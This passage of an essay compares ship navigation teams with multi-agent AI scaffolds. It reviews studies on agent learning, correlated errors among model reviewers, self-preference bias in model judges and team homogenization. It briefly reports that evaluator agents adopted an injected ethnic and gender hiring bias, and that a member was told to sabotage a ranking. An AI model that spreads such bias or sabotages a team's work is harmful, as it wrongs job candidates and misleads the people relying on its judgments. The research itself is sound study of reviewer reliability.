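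The average combines very different results across areas. The leading agent clearly improved at forecasting sales and at mapping which radio channels were in use, but gained almost nothing in a codebase, at poker or in studies of disease outbreaks. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback that the answers were wrong. Some agents also adapted quickly within one version of a task but lost nearly all the benefit when the version changed. A sailor would be in the same position if he learned one harbour and arrived at the next no better at finding good landmarks.

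Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested newer agents on machine-learning research. Each agent worked through a series of three to five related problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. In one condition it kept its session and files throughout, and in the other it started every problem afresh. All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their history. A quarter of the way through the time limit, their best solutions were on average 24 points better on a 100-point scale than when they started afresh, but by the deadline the difference was 1.2 points.

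The main measure in this test averages an agent's best score so far over the whole half hour. If one agent reaches 80 points after 5 minutes and another after 14, and neither improves further, the first averages 67 and the second 43, although their final scores are the same. Persistence raised this measure by 3.0 to 21.3 points. Final results improved by 7.6 points for Sonnet 4.6 but changed by less than one point for the other four.

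Experience mostly helped the agents get started. Once Qin and colleagues removed the advantage of an earlier, better first solution, no agent did better with its history than without it. The strongest models also had the least to gain in final results, perhaps because they already found good solutions from a fresh start. A faster start still helps when time is short, and in the artificial problem series the advantage grew on later problems for four of the five agents. But most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, and five half-hour problems are very little experience compared with a career.

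All three benchmarks kept the models' weights fixed, so they tested only learning through text and files. Agents that update their weights as they work might do better or worse.

### Lessons and skills that agents write

Crews learn from specific errors, and designers can try to reproduce this in a scaffold by having the model write a lesson after each job. Qin and colleagues gave agents such lessons on cards, each with a claim, its evidence, its scope and the conditions under which it fails. Some agents got cards from earlier problems in the same series, some got cards from an unrelated series, and some got none.

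Relevant cards gave three of the four agents a better first solution than unrelated cards did, but slowed their later search. For the fourth, Sonnet 4.6, relevant cards made the first solution worse but sped up the later search. Final results barely differed between the two kinds of card, and for two agents the unrelated cards helped about as much as the relevant ones. This would be unexpected if the content of a lesson mattered most. In some runs, an agent applied an old lesson too widely or stuck with a weaker method because of a very specific card.

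Skills, too, can be written by people or by the agent. *SkillsBench* (2026) had a model write skills in one session and a fresh instance use them in another. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) compared the two kinds of skill on financial tasks, with 5,280 evaluations per condition. *Skill∞* (2026) added a method that starts from a generic skill and repeatedly revises it. The table gives the change in score, in points out of 100, relative to the same agent with no skill.

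| Test | Skills the agent wrote | Skills people wrote | Skills a program revised repeatedly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SkillsBench*, three agents | −8.1 to −11.5 | +18.2 to +24.8 | not tested |
| *Knowledge or Calculator?* | +0.5 | +16.2 | not tested |
| *Skill∞*, GPT-6 Luna | −2.6 | +10.9 | +15.2 |

Agents evidently can follow good written advice but are weak at producing it. The last column suggests that this weakness isn't permanent. Skills that were revised repeatedly did better overall than those written by humans, although the human skills stayed ahead in three of eight areas. Repeated revision is also closer to how a sailor learns. A first attempt at writing down a procedure resembles a beginner's first guess, and the improvement comes from correction.

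On the financial tasks, the human skills helped most where they contained tested programs for the calculation. In portfolio construction the average score rose from 0.307 to 0.585, but in the analysis of companies' fundamentals it rose only from 0.458 to 0.512. Some of the apparent expertise in these skills may therefore be better tools for calculation.

A growing skill library, like a growing memory store, makes it harder for an agent to find what it needs. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents often failed to load a suitable skill even when it was directly available. They did worse when it was mixed with distracting skills, and worse still when they had to find it in a collection of 34,000. Without the skills that people had prepared for the tasks, agents performed nearly the same as they did with no skills. An experienced sailor also knows more than he can use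 at any moment, but he tends to remember the relevant knowledge when he sees a bad bearing, whereas an agent has to load the right file before it can use what the file contains.

### Knowing the other jobs from the start

The crew's career path matters because it gives the person who meets an error some knowledge of how it arose. A model can get that knowledge from training. The instance that reviews a program has never written one on this project, but its training covered a great deal of programming, so it knows how such code is written and how it typically goes wrong. It could equally write the code, run the tests or plan the job. A scaffold therefore starts with the overlapping knowledge that a crew takes years to build.

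Scaffolds have a second advantage in how knowledge overlaps between roles. On a ship the overlap is mostly one-way. The plotter knows the bearing taker's job, but a new bearing taker doesn't know the plotter's. In a scaffold, even the instance with the most junior role could criticise the plan, if its instructions and context allow it. The finding about crews therefore holds for scaffolds too, with training in place of a career, at least for kinds of work that are common in the training data.

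A model's training is a weaker substitute for career experience when the work is unusual. A model may have read thousands of explanations of how to write a database query and nothing about a company's own system for approving refunds. A person who moved up through the refunds department would know which step people usually skip. General knowledge of a job also doesn't include the errors a particular scaffold has been making.

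### Lessons that reach every copy

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued in talks since 2023 that digital systems have an advantage over people in sharing what they learn. People have to put their knowledge into sentences, and the listener has to rebuild it. Copies of one neural network can pass on the changes to their weights directly. If k copies start from the same weights w, and copy i works out a change Δᵢ from its own data, all of them can continue from

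w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ)/k

Each copy then benefits somewhat from data that only the others were trained on. This works because the copies are identical, so a given weight does the same thing in each, and because they combine their changes before they diverge. A plotter can't pass his experience to a colleague this way.

AI agents do have an advantage in building up experience, but it mostly belongs to the developer who trains the model. A thousand instances that each fix a different bug don't learn from one another unless someone collects the records, trains on them and releases the result. Every instance then gets the lessons at once, and they aren't lost when someone retires. Mistaken lessons also reach every instance, whereas a bad habit on one ship may never spread to another. Much of what an agent learns on a job shouldn't be shared anyway. For example, the fact that one company's auditors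 want dates in the old format is useless to other customers and may be confidential.

Sharing text is slower than sharing weights but easier for whoever runs the agents. In *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026), two small models trained for the purpose maintained a bank of lessons that different agents shared without any change to their own models. On average over eleven benchmarks, agents that used the bank scored 1.7 to 4.9 points higher than agents without memory. Lessons from a second harness raised the first harness's average by 2.6 points, a modest gain comparable to learning from a colleague's errors. The design of the bank mattered, because agents using three of the four rival memory systems in one set-up scored lower on average than the same agent with no memory.

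### Knowledge of this ship

Training gives a model the general part of what a sailor learns in a career, but not the local part, and a better model won't supply it either. An experienced plotter knows that haze hides a certain tower in the morning and that a new bearing taker tends to swap digits when he hurries. He also remembers that he once mistook one buoy for another off this harbour. The invoice agent would similarly need to know that one supplier prints order numbers on the second page, that the retriever often returns last year's contract first, and that the agent itself tends to count credit notes as invoices.

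A scaffold is well suited to collecting such knowledge, since its logs can hold every correction anyone makes. Someone has to turn the log into a short list of recurring errors and put it where the checking instance will read it. Agents' first attempts at skills have done poorly, so it seems sensible for a person to edit that list. Qin and colleagues recommend recording where a lesson came from, stating when it applies and revising it as evidence comes in. An entry might record that the supplier's order numbers were on page two in all twelve invoices from March, and that the agent should check page one again if the layout changes.

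A designer can test whether the list helps by giving the agent the same batch of invoices with and without it, including a few for which an old lesson no longer holds. The test needs repeating when the developer replaces the model, because the entries about the agent's own errors describe the old model and the new one may make different mistakes. The entries about suppliers will still be true.

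## What makes two members of a team independent

An instance that reviews code has had the same training as the instance that wrote it. If the writer learned something false about how a date library treats leap years, the reviewer probably learned it too and may miss the error.

A second checker helps only if it notices errors that the first one missed. Two checkers are independent when learning that one missed a particular error doesn't change the odds that the other missed it too. Giving the job to two people doesn't guarantee this. The two bearing takers on a ship stand on opposite sides, and if one misreads his scale, the other is no more likely to misread his. But both scales get their heading from the same gyrocompass, so a 3-degree error in the compass puts every bearing off by 3 degrees.

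The plotter's triangle usually exposes a compass error, because the three shifted lines no longer meet at one point, but with some landmarks they still do. Suppose one landmark lies 2 nautical miles due north of the ship and two others lie 1 mile away, at bearings of 300 and 060. The ship and all three landmarks are then on a single circle. If a compass error turns all three lines by 3 degrees, they still meet at one point on that circle, about 210 yards from the ship, and the plotter sees no sign of the error. Radar would reveal it, because it measures distance without the compass, and its distance to one of the nearer landmarks would differ by about 180 yards from the distance on the chart.

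### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors, and an error gets through only if all three miss it. If they miss errors independently, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The simplest way to add dependence is a mixture of two situations. With probability r, all the checkers share one outcome, so they either all catch the error or all miss it. Otherwise each errs on its own. If each checker misses a share m of errors and there are k checkers, then

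P(all miss) = r × m + (1 − r) × mᵏ

For three checkers with m = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.05 + 0.0005 = 0.0505, about fifty times the figure for independent checkers. The table shows how many of 10,000 errors get through. A single checker would let through 1,000.

| r | Three checkers | Ten checkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 109 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 505 | 500 |
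| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding checkers shrinks only the second term of the formula, so the total can never fall below the first term, r × m. At r = 0.5, three checkers miss about half as many errors as one, and another seven catch only five more errors.

In this model, r is also the correlation between two checkers' misses, so a designer can estimate it. Suppose the designer plants 1,000 errors and each checker misses 100. Independent checkers would have about 10 misses in common. If they have 55 in common, then r = (0.055 − 0.01) / (0.1 − 0.01) = 0.5.

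The mixture is only a rough guide, because errors also differ in how hard they are to see. Suppose nine in ten errors are easy, and each checker misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each still misses 10% overall, but three checkers who have nothing in common let through about 1.7% of errors, instead of the 0.1% they would if all errors were equally hard to see. The same problem appeared in software in 1986, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Across a million tests, more than one program failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

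Dependence has one small benefit, which is fewer false alarms. If any single objection stops the work, three independent checkers that each object to 5% of correct work will together stop 14.3% of it. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.5, they will stop 9.6%.

Independence between team members is hard to arrange. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes running each small step of a job several times and taking a majority vote. Its main proof assumes that separate calls to a model err independently, an assumption the paper later relaxes. The justification is that the calls use different random seeds and different temperatures, where temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely continuation. With 13 voters that are each wrong 5% of the time, the paper's formula gives about one wrong result in a million. If the 13 votes amount to a single vote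 in just one case out of a hundred, the rate rises to about 500 in a million.

Patel and colleagues also assume calls that go wrong rarely give the same wrong answer. They put the chance that all the wrong calls agree at no more than 1/(|Y| − 1), where |Y| is the number of possible answers. For a question with 101 possible answers, that is 1%. But a reviewer that can only pass or reject has two possible answers, so the limit is 100% and the assumption gives no protection against shared errors. Their design does spread the calls over models from different companies, which seems a better reason to expect different errors than using different random seeds.

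### Hutchins's simulated groups

In chapter 5 of *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins uses a computer simulation to test how the pattern of communication in a group affects what the group can work out. He also described the simulation in a 1991 book chapter. The simulated group is a community of small neural networks, each searching for an interpretation of the same situation.

Smart, Sycara and Richardson describe such networks in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition*. Each unit stands for a belief. A positive link joins two beliefs that support each other, and a negative link joins two that conflict. Evidence activates some units, activation spreads along the links, and the network updates until the activations settle.

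A later simulation of this type has units for "has fur", "meows" and "cat", and for "has feathers", "tweets" and "bird". If only "has feathers" is switched on at the start, "bird" and "tweets" soon come on too, without any evidence of tweeting. The three then reinforce each other. If "bird" has an activation of 0.8 and its link to "has fur" has a weight of −0.5, it pushes "has fur" down by 0.4, so evidence of fur that pushes the unit up by 0.3 has no effect. Psychologists call this pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to ignore or discount evidence against one's first interpretation.

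Hutchins let the networks influence each other and varied the strength of that influence, which he calls persuasiveness. In *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), a reposted excerpt from the chapter, he reports that the networks settled on interpretations faster as persuasiveness rose. Different groups of networks settled on different interpretations and then responded only a little to further evidence. The speed did no harm if the first interpretation was right, but if it was wrong, the group had settled on it sooner and was less likely to abandon it. According to Smart and colleagues, networks that communicated from the outset usually showed more extreme confirmation bias than isolated ones, because each was under pressure to find an interpretation it could share with the others.

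Hutchins asks whether people could ever communicate richly enough for this to happen, and answers only "perhaps." His example is a study in which witnesses to a crime described the suspect together. The group descriptions were more complete than individual ones but also contained significantly more wrong details.

Members that don't communicate at all have the opposite problem. In a second reposted excerpt, *Communications’ Role in Hierarchy* (2020), Hutchins considers a group in which one network decides for everyone. If the others can't communicate with it, their interpretations don't affect the decision, and "the wider search might as well have never happened". He mentions a ship collision in which someone in the group had the correct interpretation but it never reached the person in authority. In another version, the deciding network receives input from all the others, while they receive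 nothing from each other. It then follows the weight of their evidence and can even change its interpretation.

That arrangement is easy to copy in a scaffold. Several instances review the work without seeing each other's comments, and one instance reads all the reviews.

In *Studying the Impact of Minority Views*, Smart finds in simulations that the effect of full communication on a minority view depends on the strength of the minority's evidence. He simulated 20 identically structured networks that differed only in their evidence and their connections. Five received evidence for a cat and fifteen for a bird. When all the evidence was equally weak, connecting every network to every other one suppressed the minority's view more than looser connections did. When the five had evidence five times as strong, the fully connected group concluded that it was a cat, while the bird view prevailed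 under every other arrangement.

Both times, the fully connected group went with the side whose evidence had the larger total. When the minority's evidence was weak, it contributed 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, against the majority's 15 × 0.1 = 1.5. When the minority's evidence was strong, it contributed 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, against the same 1.5. This suggests that full communication works well when the strength of the initial evidence is a good guide to the truth, and badly when many members have weak evidence that points the wrong way.

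In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, Gabriel and O'Connor used network models of communities that learn together. They found that moderate confirmation bias often helped, because the group considered a wider range of theories for longer. Stronger bias damaged the group's ability to learn.

It is fair to doubt how well these simulations represent real teams. In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a review of the book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the network models "really do nothing for the argument". The simulations are also in tension with the first half of the chapter, which, according to UC San Diego's course guide *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 5*, argues that people work out a message's meaning together rather than simply receiving it from the sender. The simulated networks have no such process, and activation in one feeds straight into another. They also can't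 look for more evidence, as a sailor or an agent can. The simulations are best read as showing that richer communication can make a group worse, but not how often it does.

### What can differ between instances of one model

Without communication, Hutchins's networks reached different interpretations when they differed in their built-in constraints, the evidence they could reach, or their initial pattern of activation. Each of these parameters has a rough counterpart in a scaffold. The mapping below is inferred from them, and Hutchins did not propose it.

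| What differed between the networks | Nearest counterpart in a scaffold | Can it differ between instances of one model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in constraints | The model's weights | No |
| Evidence within reach | The files, search results and messages in the context, and the tools available | Yes |
| Starting state | The instructions, and whatever the instance reads first | Yes |

The first row is less strict than it looks. Instances with the same weights can respond quite differently to "find security holes" and "check the spelling", so different instructions may partly substitute for different constraints. But instructions can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If the model has learned a wrong rule for leap years, telling one instance to act as a sceptical senior engineer won't correct it, though it might prompt the instance to run a test.

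Separate contexts provide different evidence only if their contents differ. Two instances that send similar queries to the same retriever may both read the same false passage and agree because of it. Likewise, if a planning instance misreads the user's request and passes its plan to both the writer and the reviewer, the code can match the plan and still be wrong. Giving the reviewer the user's exact words provides evidence that doesn't depend on the planner.

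Random sampling also makes instances vary. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. One reviewer may begin with "This function looks correct" and another with "The loop may run once too often". Each sentence becomes part of that instance's context and influences what it writes next, so sampling works a little like giving the instances different starting states.

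How much repeated sampling helps depends on whether the model misses the same errors each time. Suppose two models each miss 10% of planted errors. Model A has a 10% chance of missing any given error on each run, while model B misses the same 10% of errors on every run. If an error counts as caught when any run flags it, three runs of model A let through one error in a thousand. Three runs of model B let through one in ten, the same as a single run. Telling the two models apart requires repeated runs on the same planted errors. At a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most likely continuation, any model behaves much like model B, so a second reviewer using the same model and text adds almost nothing.

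### One model in every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives a short proof that, under certain conditions, one model in a single conversation can stand in for a scaffold that looks like a team of planner, writer and reviewer. A workflow is a fixed scheme for which role acts when, and it is homogeneous if every role uses the same model. The paper reports that most current systems are homogeneous.

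The transcript of a job is the full record of messages and tool results. According to the proposition, the single model produces every possible transcript with the same probability as the team does, provided that:

- tools have the same effects whenever they get the same inputs;
- the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and the tool outputs;
- the model's output is deterministic, or both versions use the same random numbers.

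The proof goes step by step. The team and the single model start from the same task, so they pick the same first role. Both then call the model b with that role's instructions p and the history so far, h, so they draw the next message from the same distribution, b(· | p, h). The tools return the same results, so the two histories again match in distribution, and the argument repeats until the job ends.

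The proof works because an instance consists only of the model and the text it reads. If a navigator did the recorder's job for an hour, he would bring his own memories, habits and eyesight, and the log might well look different. A model given the reviewer's instructions and text is the reviewer in every respect that affects the output. So running the roles as separate instances doesn't by itself make them independent. Any independence has to come from differences in text or from chance.

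The paper's experiments use a slightly different version of the single model. In the proposition, each role's instructions replace those of the previous role. In the experiments, the software adds each new role's instructions to the end of one conversation, so the reviewer also sees the writer's instructions and everything the writer wrote. The proof doesn't guarantee that this version will match the team, so the experiments are separate evidence.

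Two programs, AFlow and the paper's own OneFlow, designed the workflows. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then ran each workflow at temperature zero, both as separate calls and as one conversation. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Test | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
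| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (maths) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

For OneFlow's workflows, the two versions never differ by more than 0.7 points. For AFlow's, the single conversation loses 3.7 points on HotpotQA, far more than the variation between runs, and falls below the 71.1 the model scored by simply answering the question. AFlow's designer can include steps that generate several answers and choose the most common one. In a single conversation, the model writes its second answer with the first one in view, so the answers may agree because the first influenced the second. That would explain a loss, but the paper doesn't test it.

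Seeing the whole conversation can also help. With Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, AFlow's workflow solved 86.8% of HumanEval's 164 problems with separate calls and 90.5% in one conversation, a gain of about six problems.

The single conversation is also cheaper because the model can reuse its processing of earlier text instead of rereading it for each role. For AFlow's workflow on HotpotQA, the estimated cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53. On most of these tests, the extra money spent on separate roles brought little or no benefit.

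The researchers also tried a workflow that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights differ. It scored 75.1 on HotpotQA, where AFlow's workflows using each model alone scored 72.1 and 74.6. On HumanEval it scored 87.0, below both single-model workflows (90.1 and 90.8). The researchers describe this as a pilot with an imperfectly optimised design, and both models are now old. Still, it shows that combining models with different weights doesn't automatically improve a team. Different weights can help only if the models fail on different cases and the workflow has a way to tell which model is right.

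The comparison with a crew depends on how often a reviewer catches a writer's mistakes, which the tests don't measure. They measure whether the final answer is correct. The scores would look the same whether a workflow gained nothing from its reviewer because the reviewer shared the writer's blind spots or because the writer seldom made a mistake that any reviewer could have caught.

The proposition also doesn't cover roles that see different text, since its proof assumes that every role sees the whole visible history. A reviewer that never saw the writer's reasons can judge the work afresh, but it may also reopen good decisions, as an instance can after a context reset. Hutchins's simulation is a reason to withhold the writer's conclusions from the reviewer at first, while the Qwen result is a reason to share them. A designer can test both options by planting errors in the work, running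 a reviewer on the same instructions with and without the writer's conclusions, and comparing which errors each version misses. Researchers have begun to make this kind of comparison to measure how much reviewers overlap.

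## Whether one model can check its own work in another role

On some ships, the evaluator is a qualified navigator who doesn't take bearings or draw lines on the chart. He watches the team work and judges whether its result fits what he sees outside. If the ship is heading north and he can see a buoy to the right, a fix that puts the ship east of that buoy is wrong, however small the triangle formed by the plotted lines. Seifert and Hutchins write that the role gives the team attention to the physical world that it would not reliably have otherwise. They see the same strategy in the roles of a ship's captain and the senior captain in an airline cockpit, who monitor a task that others carry out.

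Because the evaluator stays out of the calculation, the team has one fewer capable navigator working on it. He also tends to notice errors late, when someone working on the bearings might have stopped them sooner. If he joined in, the team would probably make fewer errors but miss more of the ones it made.

A scaffold can keep a checker available much more easily than a ship's crew can, because the software starts another instance with a reviewer's instructions and nobody has to leave other work. Review still adds delay, since the reviewer usually reads finished work, and the extra computation costs money. But on a ship the evaluator and the plotter are different people, while the reviewing instance may run on the same weights as the writer. In that case, the reviewer has access to the work and can be dedicated to checking it, but it has no knowledge the writer lacked unless its context adds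 some.

### One model as writer and reviewer

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex. Each model drafted solutions, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer read the problem and the draft but could not run any code, and it returned either the same program or a corrected one. Hidden tests then checked whether the final program worked.

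| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Failed drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Cost per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | none | 106 | | | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 83 | | | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model reviewing its own work doesn't necessarily miss everything it missed the first time. Many of those failures were probably slips that a second look can catch, rather than false beliefs. But the experiment has no condition in which the model solved the problem again without reviewing its first answer, so some of the repairs may have come from having a second attempt. Claude's review of its own work fixed three programs, broke three others and raised the cost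 by about 70%.

In Xiang and colleagues' own results, Claude working alone solved two more problems than Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, at about half the cost. They recommend the pairing, but for these problems it seems to make sense only if GPT-5.5 has to write the draft for some other reason.

These results mix finding an error with repairing it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) studied only error-finding. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and five errors were inserted into each, 150 in all. Song ran each of ten kinds of review three times on every piece, for 900 sessions, and later discarded 44 that had failed or that he couldn't verify.

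Precision P is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall R is the share of planted errors it finds. The score F1 = 2PR / (P + R) is high only when both are high. Song averaged the F1 scores from each session, so the last column below differs slightly from the F1 calculated from the average precision and recall beside it. All figures are percentages.

| Reviewer | What it could read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
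| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, same conversation | The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | The conversation and its first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Claude, fresh context | The work and the request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude, fresh context | The work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | The work only | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The work and the request | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |

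Reviewers in a fresh context scored 1.5 points higher than those in the same conversation, a difference well within chance. Song's earlier study, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reported a clear advantage for fresh contexts, but that test used only the first of three runs. In the new analysis, Claude reviewing a second time in the same conversation was the only reviewer that differed significantly from a fresh reader given only the work, and the second review made it less accurate.

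Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about a model checking its own work. According to the logs, Claude planted the errors, so it could already recognise each one as an error. Song didn't test the harder case, in which writer and reviewer share a false belief, such as a wrong rule for leap years. Also, a program matched findings to planted errors, mostly by line numbers and shared words, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The program counted findings about real defects that nobody had planted as false alarms, so the true precision may be higher.

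### Whether models favour their own work

A reviewer in the same conversation may also judge too kindly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate the same action as safer and more correct when it is presented as their own than when it is presented neutrally. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action, as when a coding agent reviews its pull request before closing the session. A fresh context removes the sign that the work is the model's own, provided the new prompt doesn't say "review your code".

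It is harder to measure whether a model prefers its own output when it isn't told who wrote it, because a strong model's answers may deserve a high rating. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares how different judges rank the same answer. It takes the average rank from outside judges and subtracts the rank from the model that wrote the answer. If the outside judges rank an answer 3.5 on average and its own model ranks it second, the bias is 1.5. If all the judges, including its own model, rank an answer first, the bias is zero.

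Measurements of this bias across models differ in direction. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human labels and with six unrelated judges, and found self-preference in most pairs of a judge and a related writer. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference among models for their own output, only a general preference for model-written text. If that is right, a reviewer model from another company would share that preference.

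The bias depends partly on a judge recognising its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it stronger when a judge identified an answer as its own, especially on programming problems. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reworded answers to hide which model wrote them, which made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answer over another model's correct one. Some bias remained because a judge can still recognise its own opinion when it is worded differently. Removing the bias completely would mean separating a judge's decisions from what it believes to be correct.

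A reviewer's own false beliefs seem to be a bigger problem than knowing who the author is. A designer can easily hide the author's name and style, but a reviewer that thinks 2100 is a leap year will approve a calendar that includes February 29, 2100, whoever wrote it.

### What a different model adds

Song also measured how much two reviewers' findings overlap. In the first run, Claude with a fresh context and GPT-5.4 each read only the work. Of the 150 planted errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85. The Jaccard overlap, the number both found divided by the number either found, is 35/85, or 41%.

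A second fresh review by Claude raised its total findings only from 56 to 64. Findings from two sessions of the same reviewer overlapped by 52% to 62% on average, while those from Claude and an outside model overlapped by 37% to 46%. Claude's findings in the same conversation and in a fresh context overlapped by 60%, which is within the range for two sessions of the same reviewer, so changing the context made little difference to which errors it found.

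The two models were still far from independent. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were unrelated, they would both have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they shared 65, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. As a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro found only two more errors, as we would expect if the models tend to miss the same ones.

GPT-5.4 may also have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. On the 29 pieces of work where all sessions succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. On documents, all six outside conditions did better than all four with Claude, but on programs Claude with a fresh context did best. About 9% of the outside models' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their own knowledge, mostly claims that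 a real tool or feature of the writer's environment did not exist.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors on a much larger scale. They calculated how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. Across 349 models and another 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

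Suppose a writer model gets 200 questions wrong, and a judge model that marks by comparing answers with its own gets 100 of those questions wrong too. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 100 questions, the judge approves 60 wrong answers. If they matched only at the chance rate of about one in three, it would approve about 33.

Models gave the same wrong answer more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture, were similar in size or were more accurate. But a Google model and one from the company Writer also gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. Models acting as judges in this study overrated weaker models. They underrated stronger ones because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. GPT-5.5 may have done the same when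 it reviewed Claude's work and broke 13 correct programs.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 12 models as both solvers and checkers and found that the more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker from another model family.

### When the reviewers read each other

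In the examples so far, no reviewer has had to agree with another. In Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, reviewers exchange views for five rounds. In the programming task, one instance writes code for each of 280 prompts chosen to elicit code with security flaws. Four reviewers, one each for security, correctness, efficiency and readability, score how ready the code is for use from 1 to 5. The writer revises the code, all five agents see the new version, and the cycle repeats. The researchers ran each set-up ten times with different random seeds.

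Reviewers' scores converged, and their variance fell to about half or less. Suppose four reviewers give 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a round later give 4, 4, 4 and 5. The variance drops from 1.25 to about 0.19, and the average rises from 3.5 to 4.25. Improved code could produce the same change, so convergence alone proves nothing.

The evidence of harm comes from CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of security flaw. The team process reduced flaws overall by up to half, but in code that the panel scored 3 or more, certain flaws became more common from round to round. One was the unchecked redirect, where a web page sends visitors to whatever address a link contains, including a fraudster's. These flaws got past a reviewer assigned only to security. Part of the increase may come from the cut-off of 3, since more lenient scoring lets more flawed code through. Ganesh and colleagues attribute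 the increase to both new flaws and overconfident reviewers.

An error from one member can also persist in the others after its cause is removed. In a hiring task, the researchers told one evaluator to favour candidates of certain ethnic groups and genders for two rounds. The other evaluators' scores shifted the same way and stayed shifted after the researchers withdrew the instruction.

Changing the random seed did not remove the blind spots, which came back across the ten seeds. Running the writer and reviewers on models from different companies also failed to remove them in all six pairings the researchers tried. Mixed teams did no better in hiring or in a third task, scoring conference papers. The models were mostly open ones, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi.

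*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of whether a team uses the answer when one member knows it. Four models answered separately, talked for four rounds and then voted. In ranking tasks borrowed from psychology, such as ordering 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, the researchers made one model the expert by giving it an expert's reasoning. Even when they told the other models which one was the expert, the team's ranking errors were 59% to 82% larger than the expert's alone.

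The transcripts suggest that teams fall short of their expert because they compromise. If the expert puts an item 13th and a colleague puts it 7th, the team tends to settle around 10th, which is three places wrong. On two of the three tasks, teams that proposed such compromises more often did significantly worse, and those that deferred to the expert did better. Larger teams diluted the expert's judgment more. Compromising also gave some protection against a member instructed to sabotage the ranking, who did little damage. Earlier research cited in the paper found that human teams match their expert once they know who it is. The AI teams on these tasks used small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

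On five benchmarks with stronger models, the paper reports gaps of 6.3% to 41.1% between the team and an ideal that picks a correct member on every question, which no single model achieves. The team scored half a point to two points below its best single model on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below it on a mathematics set. With 100 questions per benchmark, only the mathematics gap looks like more than noise. When the researchers named the best-placed member for each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but users of such a team wouldn't have that information because it comes from knowing the answers.

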